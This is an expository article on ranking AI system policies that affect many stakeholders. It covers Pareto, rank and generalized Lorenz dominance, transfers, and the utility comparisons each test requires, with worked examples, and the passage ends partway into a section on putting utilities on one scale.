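# Ranking AI policies by sorted utilities: Lorenz dominance and ordered weighted averages

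## Background: why almost every policy is Pareto-efficient when many people are affected

An AI system that acts for many people follows a policy, a rule that fixes what it does in each situation. Any policy suits some people better than others, so whoever builds or regulates the system needs a way to decide which of the available policies are acceptable and which is best. One group of methods lists how well each person fares under a policy, sorts the list from worst-off to best-off, and compares the sorted lists. Its main tools are generalized Lorenz dominance, which compares running totals from the bottom of the list upwards, and ordered weighted averages, which multiply each value by a weight for its position and add up the results. Both ignore which person is in which position. The first reason to ignore this is that Pareto dominance, a less drastic test that keeps track of who is who,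 almost never ranks one policy above another when the policies affect many people.

### Policies, utility vectors and Pareto dominance

Suppose an AI system balances an electricity grid, and its policy determines which districts lose power when supply runs short, for how long, and when to draw down the reserves. The policy's stakeholders are the n people or groups whose interests it should serve, which could be four districts or four million households. Given a model of what would happen under a policy, an analyst can assign each stakeholder a utility, a number that is higher the better that stakeholder fares. Listed in a fixed order, these numbers form the utility vector u = (u1, ..., un). *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) sets up the problem of aligning an AI system with several people in a similar way. Everyone shares one Markov decision process (a standard model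 of an environment that moves from state to state as the system acts), each person has their own reward function, and the task is to find one policy for the whole group.

Policy P Pareto-dominates policy Q if every stakeholder does at least as well under P as under Q, and at least one does better. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no available policy dominates it. For example, with three stakeholders, a policy with utilities (5, 5, 7) dominates one with utilities (5, 4, 7). But neither (5, 5, 7) nor (9, 5, 6) dominates the other, because the first stakeholder does better under (9, 5, 6) and the third does better under (5, 5, 7).

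The test has two attractions. Moving from a dominated policy to one that dominates it leaves nobody worse off, so hardly anyone will object. The test also compares each stakeholder's utility under P only with the same stakeholder's utility under Q, so nobody has to know whether a 6 for one household is as good as a 6 for another. The drawback is that a single stakeholder who prefers Q, however slightly, prevents P from dominating Q, no matter how much the other n − 1 would gain.

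### Where a rule for combining interests enters a safety specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes equipping AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the outside world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model or, failing that, bounds the probability that it does not. An analyst can work out each stakeholder's utility from the consequences the world model describes, but the model does not evaluate those consequences. Any rule for combining stakeholders' interests therefore has to be part of the specification, which the framework defines as encoding society's risk criteria, "ideally" set by collective deliberation. Even a perfect verifier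 cannot correct a poor rule. The paper also excludes unbounded evaluations of the state of the world from specifications, since a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely and then stop optimising. A combined score would thus enter as a threshold to reach, or in some other bounded form.

Which rule to use remains open. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls disagreement between people about how AI should behave "fundamentally unsolvable". It suggests that work on balancing their views may benefit from combining multiobjective techniques with social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from the British public funder the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), sought social choice mechanisms or "quantitative bargaining solutions"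 for stakeholders with irreconcilable goals and risk tolerances, and ways to explore the set of Pareto-efficient policies. According to the wider programme's current page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency revised its thesis in May 2026 to concentrate on a toolkit for formal verification and on cybersecurity.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models the AI system as a social choice function, with stakeholders as voters and outcomes as candidates. By that standard, many present systems are worse than a dictatorship, in which at least one voter counts, because they have no way to take in anyone's preferences. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how individual attitudes should determine which options society accepts. Each person reports a utility for every option and a threshold above which they consent to it. A procedure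 then returns the set of options with collective consent, which may contain all of them or none. An option can fail because too few people consent to it, because it disproportionately burdens a minority, or because a decisively better option exists. The procedure leaves the final choice among the accepted options to a later stage.

Pareto dominance is the simplest sense in which one policy can be decisively better than another. With many stakeholders, a rule that accepts a policy only if no available policy dominates it would exclude almost nothing, although it would give the verifier a precise condition to check.

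### The chance that one policy dominates another

Suppose two policies, P and Q, affect n stakeholders. Each stakeholder's utilities under P and Q are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, and the stakeholders are independent of one another. Ties then have probability zero, so P is better than Q for any given stakeholder with probability 1/2, and better for all n with probability 2^-n. Q dominates P with the same probability, and they cannot both dominate, so the probability that neither does is 1 − 2^(1−n).

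| Stakeholders (n) | Chance that Q dominates P | Chance that neither dominates | Average number of dominators of P among a billion rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 50% | 250 million |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 93.75% | 31 million |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 99.8% | 977,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million | 99.9998% | 954 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^-31 | 1 − 1.6 × 10^-30 | 8 × 10^-22 |

The averages in the last column overstate how useful dominance is in the middle rows. With 20 stakeholders, the average of 954 dominators comes mostly from policies that are poor for nearly everybody, while the median policy has only about three dominators among the billion.

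At n = 100, the chance that at least one of a billion rivals dominates P is at most the sum of their separate chances, 10^9 × 2^-100, which is below 10^-21. This bound holds even though the chances are not independent, since all the rivals are compared with the same P. A billion policies form about 10^18 ordered pairs, so by the same reasoning the chance that any policy in the set dominates any other is below 10^-12, and almost certainly all billion are Pareto-efficient. With 37 or more stakeholders, a given policy already has less than a 1% chance of being dominated by any of a billion rivals.

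Engineers know this effect from design problems with many objectives, such as cost, weight and reliability, where each objective corresponds to a stakeholder here. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) give the same formula in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*. They show that with m independent objectives, one of two solutions dominates the other with probability 1/2^(m−1). For μ randomly chosen pairs, the chance that neither solution dominates the other in any pair is (1 − 1/2^(m−1))^μ, or about 97% with 16 objectives and a thousand pairs.

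They also counted the Pareto-optimal solutions in NK-landscapes, artificial problems in which a solution is a string of bits and each objective is the average of random contributions from the bits. They used strings of ten bits, which give 1,024 possible solutions, generated 30 random instances, and varied the number of objectives from 2 to 20. With two objectives, fewer than 5% of solutions were Pareto-optimal. The share reached about half at seven objectives and passed 99% at twenty. In a separate experiment, they compared one solution with random rivals. With two objectives and one rival, the solution was undominated about 70% of the time, close to the 75% expected if the objectives were independent. With two objectives and a thousand rivals, it was undominated less than 2% of the time. With more than twelve objectives, it was undominated more than 90% of the time, however many rivals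 they drew.

Procedures that rely on dominance to tell better options from worse fail when almost every option is nondominated. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (Corne and Knowles, 2007) describes this problem in evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and breed from the better ones. When almost every candidate is nondominated, such an algorithm in the limit selects at random from the best solutions it has so far. Corne and Knowles concluded that it needs some further order of preference among nondominated solutions. A regulator choosing from a list of Pareto-efficient policies has much the same problem.

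### Correlated interests

Independence is an idealisation. For example, a policy that prevents blackouts is better for almost everyone than one that does not. Allmendinger and colleagues did not vary the correlation between objectives. They attribute the small gaps between their formula and their counts to weak correlations that arose by chance in the random instances, and they cite earlier experiments on the effect of stronger correlations.

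Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012), in *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, built NK-landscapes in which they could set the correlation between every pair of objectives. They used strings of 18 bits, which give 262,144 solutions, and averaged over 30 landscapes for each setting. With five objectives and a correlation of −0.2, about one solution in ten was Pareto-efficient, or some 26,000. At a correlation of 0.9, the share was about one in ten thousand, or some 26. Correlation affected the share about as much as the number of objectives did.

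Five objectives are few, but a simple model lets us calculate the effect of correlation for any number n of stakeholders. Suppose each policy has a general quality that benefits every stakeholder equally, plus a separate personal effect on each, and all these components are drawn independently from the same distribution. Any two stakeholders' utilities then have a correlation of 1/2. P dominates Q when P's advantage in general quality is larger than its disadvantage in personal effect for every stakeholder. The general advantage and the n personal disadvantages are independent and have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and P dominates Q with probability 1/(n + 1). At n = 100 this is about 1%, compared with 8 × 10^-31 if utilities were independent. Among a billion rivals, about ten million would dominate a given policy on average, so dominance would rule out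 many policies.

The number of policies that Pareto dominance can rule out depends on how many are compared. With a million stakeholders, the probability in the same model that one policy dominates another falls to one in a million, so a shortlist of a thousand policies would contain about one case of dominance. People making a shortlist have also usually dropped the plainly bad policies before comparing the rest, which removes much of the variation in general quality that dominance depends on.

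Conflict between stakeholders can prevent Pareto dominance even when few people are affected. If two stakeholders rank the available policies in exactly opposite orders, no policy dominates any other, even if everyone else agrees. The same is true when policies differ only in how they divide a fixed total, for instance when districts share a fixed supply of electricity and each district's utility is proportional to the amount it receives. Verel and colleagues show that, in their landscapes, a correlation common to all pairs of M objectives cannot fall below −1/(M − 1). For a hundred stakeholders that limit is about −0.01, so the people in a large population cannot all have sharply opposed interests. But the population can easily include a few sharply opposed pairs, which are enough to prevent dominance.

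The 2^-n calculation is therefore a poor guide to a random mix of good and bad policies. It better describes the policies left after the bad ones are removed, when each one helps some people at the expense of others.

### Five policies and four stakeholders

A case small enough to check by hand shows the difficulty. The utilities are illustrative.

| Policy | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Stakeholder 3 | Stakeholder 4 |
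|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| E | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

All five policies are Pareto-efficient because none dominates another. Stakeholder 1 does better under A than under any other policy, so nothing dominates A. Nothing dominates E either, because stakeholder 2 does best under it. Only E gives stakeholder 2 at least the 8 that B does, but E is worse than B for stakeholder 1. A policy that dominates C would have to give stakeholders 1 and 2 at least 4 each, and no other policy does. Only A gives stakeholder 1 at least the 6 that D does, but A gives stakeholder 4 only 3, compared with 6 under D. Few people would call the five policies equally good, though, because E gives two stakeholders everything they could want and the other two almost nothing.

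Majority rule helps little. It applies to people the "favour" relation, one of the ranking methods that Corne and Knowles compared, which prefers whichever solution is better on more objectives. Here it ranks C ahead of B by two to one and D ahead of B by three to one, but it ties the other eight pairs at two against two. In larger cases it can also produce cycles, with P ahead of Q, Q ahead of R and R ahead of P.

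Average ranking usually did best in their tests, on problems with 5 to 20 objectives. It ranks the solutions on each objective and adds up the ranks, as the Borda count does with ballots in an election. In the example, C and D tie for the best total at 11, with A and E at 12 and B at 13. Because a rank depends on which policies are being compared, adding or removing one can change the order of the others. Ranks also ignore the size of differences. Stakeholder 3 has 2 under B and 1 under E, and stakeholder 1 has 9 under A and 6 under D, but each of these gaps counts as one place.

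Dominance, majority counts and average ranks all track each person from one policy to the next. Moving from A to B, stakeholder 2 gains six and stakeholder 3 loses four, and we cannot settle the comparison without deciding whose change matters more. If we compare positions instead, the worst-off stakeholder has 2 under both policies, although it is a different person in each.

Safety engineers already use criteria that ignore who is harmed. Societal risk curves, long familiar in nuclear energy and aviation, plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. ARIA hopes to adapt these curves for high-stakes AI. The question here is whether AI policies can be ranked similarly, by sorting each utility vector from worst-off to best-off and comparing the policies position by position, regardless of who holds each position.

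## Sorting utilities and testing one policy against another

Sorting a utility vector discards which stakeholder gets which utility, so it is acceptable only if the evaluation should not depend on that information. Under this requirement, which economists call anonymity, permuting the stakeholders' utilities leaves the evaluation of a policy unchanged, so (5, 5, 7) and (7, 5, 5) are equally good. In the lecture slides *Computational Social Choice*, which follow a textbook by Hervé Moulin, Endriss (2008) requires every ordering of policies to satisfy anonymity. He also requires unanimity, which ranks a policy below any other that Pareto-dominates it.

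Anonymity treats (5, 5, 7) and (7, 5, 5) as equally good, which presupposes that a 7 for the first stakeholder is worth as much as a 7 for the third. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) likewise argues that the usual anonymity axiom is too strong when nothing makes one person's well-being comparable with another's. This section assumes that all utilities are on one scale, and the next section explains how to build one.

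### Rank dominance

Let x(k) denote the utility of the k-th worst-off stakeholder under policy x, so that x(1) ≤ x(2) ≤ ... ≤ x(n). Policy x rank-dominates policy y if x(k) is at least as high as y(k) at every position k, and higher at one or more. In the example with five policies, A gives (9, 2, 6, 3), or (2, 3, 6, 9) after sorting, and B gives (3, 8, 2, 5), or (2, 3, 5, 8). A equals B in the two lowest positions and is higher in the two highest, so A rank-dominates B, although neither Pareto-dominates the other.

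Rank dominance is what Pareto dominance becomes once anonymity is added: x rank-dominates y exactly when x Pareto-dominates some permutation of y.

Suppose first that x rank-dominates y. We can reassign y's utilities, giving the lowest to the stakeholder who is worst-off under x, the second-lowest to the second-worst-off, and so on. Each stakeholder has at least as much under x as under this permutation of y, and at least one has more.

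Now suppose that x Pareto-dominates z, where z is a permutation of y. The k worst-off stakeholders under x each have utility at most x(k), and none of them does better under z. At least k entries of z are therefore at most x(k), so z(k) ≤ x(k). This holds for every k, and the inequality is strict for at least one k because x has a higher total than z. Sorting z gives the same list as sorting y, so x rank-dominates y.

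In the example, A Pareto-dominates only one of B's 24 permutations, (8, 2, 5, 3). Sorting removes the need to search for it.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes reached the idea through permutations in *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles* (1966). He considered two people, each of whom ranks all the consequences that could happen to either of them. By one person's ranking, a pair of consequences, one for each person, is "more just than" another pair if it is Pareto better, either as it stands or after the two people swap places. Suppes proved that this relation is a strict partial order, so it has no cycles but can leave many pairs unranked. Amartya Sen gave a version for any number of people in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), and the result is now called the Suppes–Sen grading principle.

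Rank dominance can also be checked by counting the stakeholders whose utility is t or lower. Policy x rank-dominates y exactly when this count is no larger under x than under y for every t, and smaller for at least one t. At t = 5, for instance, the count is two under A and three under B. Dividing the counts by n gives the cumulative distribution function of the utilities, and statisticians call the relation first-order stochastic dominance. Saposnik (1981), in *Rank-dominance in income distributions*, proved the equivalence for incomes.

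The test can also be stated using welfare functions, which turn a utility vector into a single score. A welfare function is symmetric if permuting the utilities does not change the score, and increasing if the score rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses. Policy x rank-dominates y exactly when every symmetric, increasing welfare function gives x the higher score.

If x rank-dominates y, then x's sorted list Pareto-dominates y's. A symmetric function gives each policy the same score as its sorted list, so if it is also increasing, it scores x higher. For the converse, suppose that x does not rank-dominate y. Unless the two sorted lists are identical, some position k has y(k) > x(k). Score each policy by the number of stakeholders who have more than x(k), plus a tiny multiple of total utility. The number of such stakeholders is at most n − k under x and at least n − k + 1 under y, so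 y gets the higher score.

Anyone who rejects a verdict of rank dominance must reject either anonymity or the idea that a gain for some without a loss to others is an improvement. Infinite populations, such as an endless series of generations, are harder to handle. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) defines the same principle for infinite sequences, where anonymity and Pareto dominance conflict if a single numerical score must represent the ranking.

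Another argument for rank dominance comes from Saposnik (1988), *The distribution of income, incomplete information and the rank and Pareto criteria*, which considers people who do not know which position they will occupy and who maximise expected utility given their own beliefs about it. If one distribution rank-dominates another, they all prefer the dominant one, whatever odds each assigns to each position.

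How much rank dominance adds to Pareto dominance depends on which policies are available. Saposnik (1983), in *On evaluating income distributions*, showed that it rules out nothing beyond Pareto dominance if and only if the set of attainable distributions meets a symmetry condition, which he called "equal opportunity". The simplest case is a set that contains every permutation of each of its members. If A rank-dominates B, then some permutation of A Pareto-dominates B, and that permutation is also in the set. In the example, the permutation is (3, 9, 2, 6), and B was Pareto-efficient only because no policy delivers that permutation. If a grid operator could freely swap any two districts' positions, rank dominance would rule out only the policies that Pareto dominance already does.

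### Transfers and running totals

Rank dominance contains no preference for equality, which limits the outcomes it can rank. Suppes applied his version to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to confess. Going free scores 4, a conviction on a minor charge 3, a reduced sentence 2 and the maximum sentence 1. If neither confesses, the outcome is (3, 3). If both do, it is (2, 2), and if only one does, it is (4, 1) or (1, 4). Rank dominance places (3, 3) above (2, 2) but cannot compare either of them with (4, 1). Suppes thought the relation too weak to help the prisoners much in deciding what to do.

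The transfer principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, adds a cautious preference for equality. Moving utility from a better-off stakeholder to a worse-off one is a strict improvement if the amount is less than the gap between them. Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of (14, 6) and (10, 10), where a transfer of 4 turns the first vector into the second. Transferring exactly 8 would make the stakeholders trade places, which changes nothing under anonymity, and transferring more would leave them further apart than before. The transfer doesn't have to be possible in practice, because the principle is a way of comparing two policies whose utilities differ by that amount.

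The transfer principle can rank more pairs of outcomes when combined with Pareto dominance. In the prisoner's dilemma, transferring 1 from the first prisoner to the second turns (4, 1) into (3, 2), and a gain of 1 for the second prisoner turns that into (3, 3). So (3, 3) is better than (4, 1), provided that the differences between the scores are meaningful, not only their order.

Searching for such chains among a million stakeholders would be impractical, but comparing running totals makes the search unnecessary. Let Lk be the sum of the k lowest utilities, x(1) + ... + x(k), which is also the smallest total utility of any group of k stakeholders. The list (L1, ..., Ln) is x's generalized Lorenz vector. Policy x Lorenz-dominates policy y if x's generalized Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates y's.

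Neither a Pareto improvement nor a transfer can lower any of the totals Lk, where Lk is the smallest total utility of any k stakeholders. A Pareto improvement leaves no group of k stakeholders with less. In a transfer, a better-off stakeholder i gives a worse-off stakeholder j an amount no larger than the gap between them. A group that contains both or neither of them keeps its total, and a group that contains only j gains. A group that contains only i loses the amount, but i still has at least as much as j had before. The group's total is therefore at least what it would have been before the transfer with j in i's place, which was at least Lk.

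The converse also holds. Perny and colleagues restate the theorem that if x Lorenz-dominates y, some series of transfers and Pareto improvements turns y into x. One such series is easy to construct:

1. Sort both vectors. If x has the higher total, give the difference to the best-off stakeholder under y. This raises only the last running total.
2. Find the lowest position at which y is above x, and the closest position below it at which y is short of x. Transfer utility from the higher position to the lower one until one of them matches x.
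3. Repeat step 2 until the sorted lists are the same, which takes at most n − 1 transfers. No running total of y overtakes that of x on the way.
4. Swap stakeholders until each has the utility that x gives them. A swap is a transfer of the whole gap.

Policy D gives the four stakeholders utilities of (6, 3, 3, 6), and policy C gives them (4, 4, 5, 5). Two transfers are enough to turn D into C. Moving 2 from stakeholder 1 to stakeholder 3 gives (4, 3, 5, 6), and moving 1 from stakeholder 4 to stakeholder 2 then gives C.

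The theorem began as pure mathematics. According to *A model of social welfare improving transfers* (Magdalou, 2021), G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya published a first version in 1929 and a complete one in 1934, though the complete version is spread across several results. They compared vectors with the same total. The 1929 version obtains x by multiplying y by a doubly stochastic matrix rather than by making transfers. Such a matrix is a square table of non-negative numbers in which each row and each column adds up to one. *Relative Volume of Comparable Pairs under Semigroup Majorization* (Cunden, Czartowski and colleagues, 2024) explains that, by a theorem of Birkhoff, this is equivalent to x being a weighted average of permutations of y. For example, C is the average of three permutations of D: (3, 3, 6, 6), (6, 3, 6, 3) and (3, 6, 3, 6). A lottery with an equal chance of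 each would give every stakeholder, on average, what C gives them.

Mathematicians call the relation majorization and write it in the opposite direction, so y majorizes x when x is the more equal vector. They also usually sort from the largest entry down. This matters when the vectors' totals differ, because the "weak majorization" that Cunden and colleagues define compares running totals starting with the largest entry, and is not generalized Lorenz dominance.

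Economists took up the theorem decades later. In a survey, Le Breton credits Serge-Christophe Kolm, writing in 1967 and 1969, with first seeing its use for welfare economics, and Anthony Atkinson with doing so independently in 1970. Their work concerned the Lorenz curve, which shows what share of all income the poorest k per cent of people hold. The curve does not reflect the size of the total, so (1, 1) has a more equal curve than (9, 10), although everyone is much better off under (9, 10). In 1983 Anthony Shorrocks multiplied the curve by mean income, which gives the running totals above, divided by n. Nanak Kakwani published the same extension a year later. Comparing AI policies requires this extension because two policies will rarely produce exactly the same total.

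By Shorrocks's theorem, if x and y have different sorted utilities, x Lorenz-dominates y exactly when every symmetric, increasing and concave welfare function scores x at least as high as y. A welfare function is concave if the score of an average of two vectors is never lower than the average of their scores.

When each running total Lk is at least as high for x as for y, there are two cases. If the overall totals are equal, Birkhoff's theorem lets us write x as an average of permutations of y. A symmetric function has the same value at every permutation of y, so if it is also concave, its value at x is at least its value at y. If x has the higher overall total, x is a Pareto improvement on such an average, so the result still holds for functions that never fall when someone gains. Conversely, each Lk is itself symmetric and concave, and it never falls when someone gains. If all such functions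 are at least as high for x as for y, then so is each Lk.

In statistics, Lorenz dominance is called second-order stochastic dominance. For a given threshold t, the total shortfall is the sum of the amounts by which stakeholders' utilities fall below t. Policy x Lorenz-dominates y when its total shortfall is no larger than y's at every threshold and smaller at some threshold. In *Evaluating Dominance Ranking of PSID Incomes*, Maasoumi and Heshmati apply the test to household incomes from a long-running American survey and state the condition in terms of generalized Lorenz curves. When two of these curves cross, neither distribution dominates.

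The thresholds at which the curves cross show why people may disagree about two policies. Policy C has a smaller total shortfall than A for every threshold between 2 and 7, and a larger one for every threshold above 7. Someone who wants to keep people from falling below 5 will prefer C, while someone who is still concerned about people at 8 may prefer A.

Maasoumi and Heshmati also describe the next refinement, which requires "transfer sensitivity", meaning that transfers count for more lower down the distribution. The result is third-order stochastic dominance, which can rank some distributions whose curves cross. It cannot rank A against C, because the better policy must still have both a total and a minimum utility at least as high as the other's, and A has the higher total while C has the higher minimum.

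### Running the test

Suppose an analyst has a list of policies and a utility for each stakeholder under each of them. The test takes three steps:

1. Sort each policy's utilities from lowest to highest.
2. Add them up from the bottom to get the running totals.
3. For each pair of policies, compare the running totals position by position. If one policy is at least as high throughout and higher somewhere, remove the other.

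Leaving out step 2 gives the test for rank dominance. In the example, the results are as follows.

| Policy | Sorted utilities | Running totals | Policies that rank-dominate it | Policies that Lorenz-dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 6, 9 | 2, 5, 11, 20 | none | none |
| B | 2, 3, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 10, 18 | A | A, C, D |
| C | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 8, 13, 18 | none | none |
| D | 3, 3, 6, 6 | 3, 6, 12, 18 | none | C |
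| E | 1, 1, 10, 10 | 1, 2, 12, 22 | none | none |

Rank dominance removes B and leaves A, C, D and E. Lorenz dominance also removes D, because C's first three running totals are higher than D's and its fourth is equal. This leaves A, C and E. E remains even though it gives two stakeholders only 1 each, because its last running total, 22, is the highest.

Sorting n utilities takes about n log n operations, and comparing two policies takes at most n. With m policies, sorting takes on the order of m·n·log n operations and comparing every pair takes on the order of m²·n. For a thousand policies and a million stakeholders, that is about 20 billion operations to sort and at most 500 billion to compare, which an ordinary computer can manage.

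Two shortcuts reduce the work. First, a comparison can stop once each policy has been ahead on at least one running total, because neither can then dominate the other. Comparing the lowest utilities and the overall totals is often enough to show this. For example, A has a lower minimum than C but a higher total, so neither dominates. Second, the analyst can sort the policies by the sum of their running totals, highest first. A policy always comes after any policy that Lorenz-dominates it, so the analyst needs to compare each policy only with the earlier ones not already found to be dominated. Here the order is C, D, A, E, B, and five comparisons are enough instead of ten. All this assumes that the policies can be listed, but an AI system usually has far too many possible policies for that. A later section covers how to search among them.

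The vectors must also have the same length, and each entry counts once. If the stakeholders are groups, a village carries as much weight as a city unless the analyst repeats each group's utility in proportion to its size. The usual justification for repeating entries is Dalton's principle of population, which treats a distribution and an exact replication of it as equivalent.

A safety specification could make the same comparison against a fixed reference policy, such as how operators run the grid today. It would accept an AI system's policy only if each running total is at least as high as the reference policy's. The verifier would have to check n inequalities, and the system can satisfy the requirement in full, as Dalrymple and colleagues want of a specification.

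### Between rank dominance and Lorenz dominance

A decision-maker might accept anonymity but find the transfer principle too strong. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a range of tests between rank dominance and Lorenz dominance, controlled by a number λ from 0 to 1. At each position k, the test mixes the sorted utility and the running total, giving λ·x(k) + (1 − λ)·Lk. Policy x λ-Lorenz-dominates y if x's list of mixtures Pareto-dominates y's. Setting λ = 0 gives Lorenz dominance, and λ = 1 gives rank dominance. In the paper's example, (4, 2) beats (1, 3) at λ = 1 because the sorted lists are (2, 4) and (1, 3). Michailidis and colleagues describe λ as moving between Lorenz and Pareto dominance, but Pareto dominance doesn't rank the unsorted pair in this example, so the test at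 λ = 1 is not the same as Pareto dominance.

They prove that lowering λ can only shrink the set of undominated policies. The mixture at position k equals x(k) + (1 − λ)·L(k−1), the utility at that position plus a discounted total for everyone below it. The running totals can be built up from the mixtures one position at a time, so a policy that is ahead of another on all the mixtures is also ahead on all the running totals. Lowering λ adds more of those running totals to each mixture, so the policy stays ahead.

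In practice, λ determines how much a worse-off stakeholder must gain to make up for a better-off one's loss. Suppose one policy takes an amount a from a better-off stakeholder and gives an amount b to a worse-off one, compared with another policy, without changing anyone's position. By the same formula, the mixture at the better-off stakeholder's position changes by (1 − λ)·b − a, so the change is an improvement only if b is at least a/(1 − λ). The gain must be at least as large as the loss at λ = 0, twice as large at λ = 0.5, and ten times as large at λ = 0.9. For example, (5, 5) dominates (3, 6) for any λ up to 0.5, because the worse-off stakeholder gains 2 and the better-off one loses 1.

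A pure transfer, in which the gain equals the loss, is therefore an improvement only at λ = 0. For any positive λ, C no longer dominates D, because both have a total of 18 and the best-off stakeholder has 5 under C and 6 under D. In the example, every positive λ leaves A, C, D and E undominated, just as rank dominance does. Setting λ even slightly above zero replaces the exact transfer principle with a demand for some net gain.

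Michailidis and colleagues tested the idea on transport planning. A neural network lays out a transport line across a map of Xi'an or Amsterdam, and each objective is the share of one group's travel demand that the line satisfies. The experiments use between two and ten groups, formed by dividing neighbourhoods by house price. Policies with λ close to 0 scored well on a measure that multiplies total satisfaction by one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. Policies with λ close to 1 scored worse on that measure but covered a wider range of trade-offs. Lines planned from the same starting point with λ = 0 and λ = 1 ran in similar directions but could differ substantially in their station locations and the areas they crossed.

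### Is the transfer principle a good rule for AI policies?

The best argument for the transfer principle is that it is a weak assumption. If x Lorenz-dominates y, x's last running total is at least as high as y's, so choosing x over y never sacrifices total utility for equality. The first running total is also at least as high, so the worst-off stakeholder under x has at least as much utility as the worst-off under y. Someone who cares only about the total and someone who cares only about the worst-off can therefore both accept every Lorenz-dominance ranking. Perny and colleagues note that Lorenz dominance is the smallest transitive relation that respects both Pareto dominance and transfers, so it includes only the rankings that those two principles imply.

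Because of this caution, Lorenz dominance can keep very unequal policies. Michailidis and colleagues compare (8, 0) with (3, 4). The running totals are (0, 8) and (3, 7), so neither dominates, and (8, 0) is kept because its total is one unit higher, even though it leaves someone with nothing. Even with a million stakeholders, a policy that gives everyone 5 does not dominate one that gives a single person 5,000,001 and everybody else zero. Conversely, Lorenz dominance does not rule out a policy that raises the worst-off person from 1 to 1.01 and cuts everyone else from 100 to 1.01.

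Michailidis and colleagues call the survival of (8, 0) a limitation of Lorenz dominance and work around it during training. One of their methods takes the outcome with the highest total, divides that total equally, and favours outcomes close to the result. On the raw numbers, the target here would be (4, 4), which is 1 unit from (3, 4) and about 5.7 from (8, 0). This eliminates (8, 0), but only by adding a preference for equality that does not follow from the transfer principle. Putting weights on the positions, covered in a later section, makes such a preference explicit.

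Thresholds are a more direct challenge to the principle. Suppose each household needs a utility of 5 to keep its medical equipment running. A transfer of 2 turns (6, 2) into (4, 4), which leaves neither household with enough. The number of households above the threshold is a symmetric score that never falls when someone gains, but it is not concave, so it can conflict with Lorenz dominance. A defender of the principle can reply that utility should already reflect the loss of the equipment, in which case the first household loses much more than 2. This reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the utilities being accurate.

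The deepest objection is that the right numbers may be impossible to get. Anonymity and rank dominance require only level comparisons, which are judgements that one person is better off than another. The transfer principle also requires that one person's loss of 2 be the same size as another person's gain of 2. Squaring every utility preserves all level comparisons, and A still rank-dominates B. But C's running totals become (16, 32, 57, 82) and D's become (9, 18, 54, 90), so C no longer dominates D.

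If the true utilities are an increasing, concave function of the ones the analyst used, such as their square roots, every verdict of Lorenz dominance still holds. This is because an increasing, concave function of another such function is also increasing and concave, so the welfare functions that give the verdict already include all those that the change of scale could produce. The verdicts therefore hold if the analyst's numbers exaggerate differences among the well-off, but may not hold if they understate those differences.

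Endriss sets out a theorem, due to Peter Hammond and to Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, about complete rankings that satisfy anonymity and unanimity and use only level comparisons, meaning that they do not change when the same increasing function is applied to everyone's utility. Any such ranking has a "rank dictator", a position k such that the policy with the higher utility at k ranks higher. If k is above the lowest position, a transfer from the person at k to someone worse off lowers the utility at k, so the policy ranks lower after the transfer. A ranking that also satisfies the transfer principle must therefore have its rank dictator at the lowest position. The worst-off stakeholder then decides every comparison in which the lowest utilities differ, however small the difference and however much everyone else loses.

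Economists studying ordered categories such as health status have also tried replacing ordinary transfers with Hammond transfers, as Magdalou describes. In a Hammond transfer, a better-off person moves down and a worse-off person moves up, narrowing the gap between them. The two amounts need not match, so nobody has to measure them. But a tiny gain for the worse-off person then justifies any loss for the better-off one, as long as their order does not reverse. Avoiding that conclusion means claiming to know something about the size of gains and losses, not only who is better off than whom.

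## Putting everyone's utility on one scale

Unlike Pareto dominance, sorting compares one person's utility with another's. In the example, A beats B at the top position because stakeholder 1's 9 counts as more than stakeholder 2's 8. That comparison is meaningless if the two numbers come from different scales.

### Which comparisons each test needs

Amartya Sen's 1970 book treats a choice rule as a function that takes everyone's utilities and returns a ranking of the options. Any claim about what can be compared between people then becomes an invariance condition, which requires the ranking to stay the same when a change to the utilities loses no meaningful information. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) sets out six such conditions. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) adds conditions for richer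 information, such as a fixed norm. In the table, φ stands for any strictly increasing function, α for any number and β for any positive number. A subscript i means that φ, α or β can differ between stakeholders.

| What is comparable between people | Changes that must not affect the ranking | A test that meets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | φi(ui), or αi + βi·ui | Pareto dominance |
| Levels | φ(ui) | Rank dominance |
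| Differences | αi + β·ui | Highest total |
| Levels and differences | α + β·ui | Lorenz dominance, OWA |
| Levels, differences and a fixed norm at zero | β·ui | Number of people below the norm |

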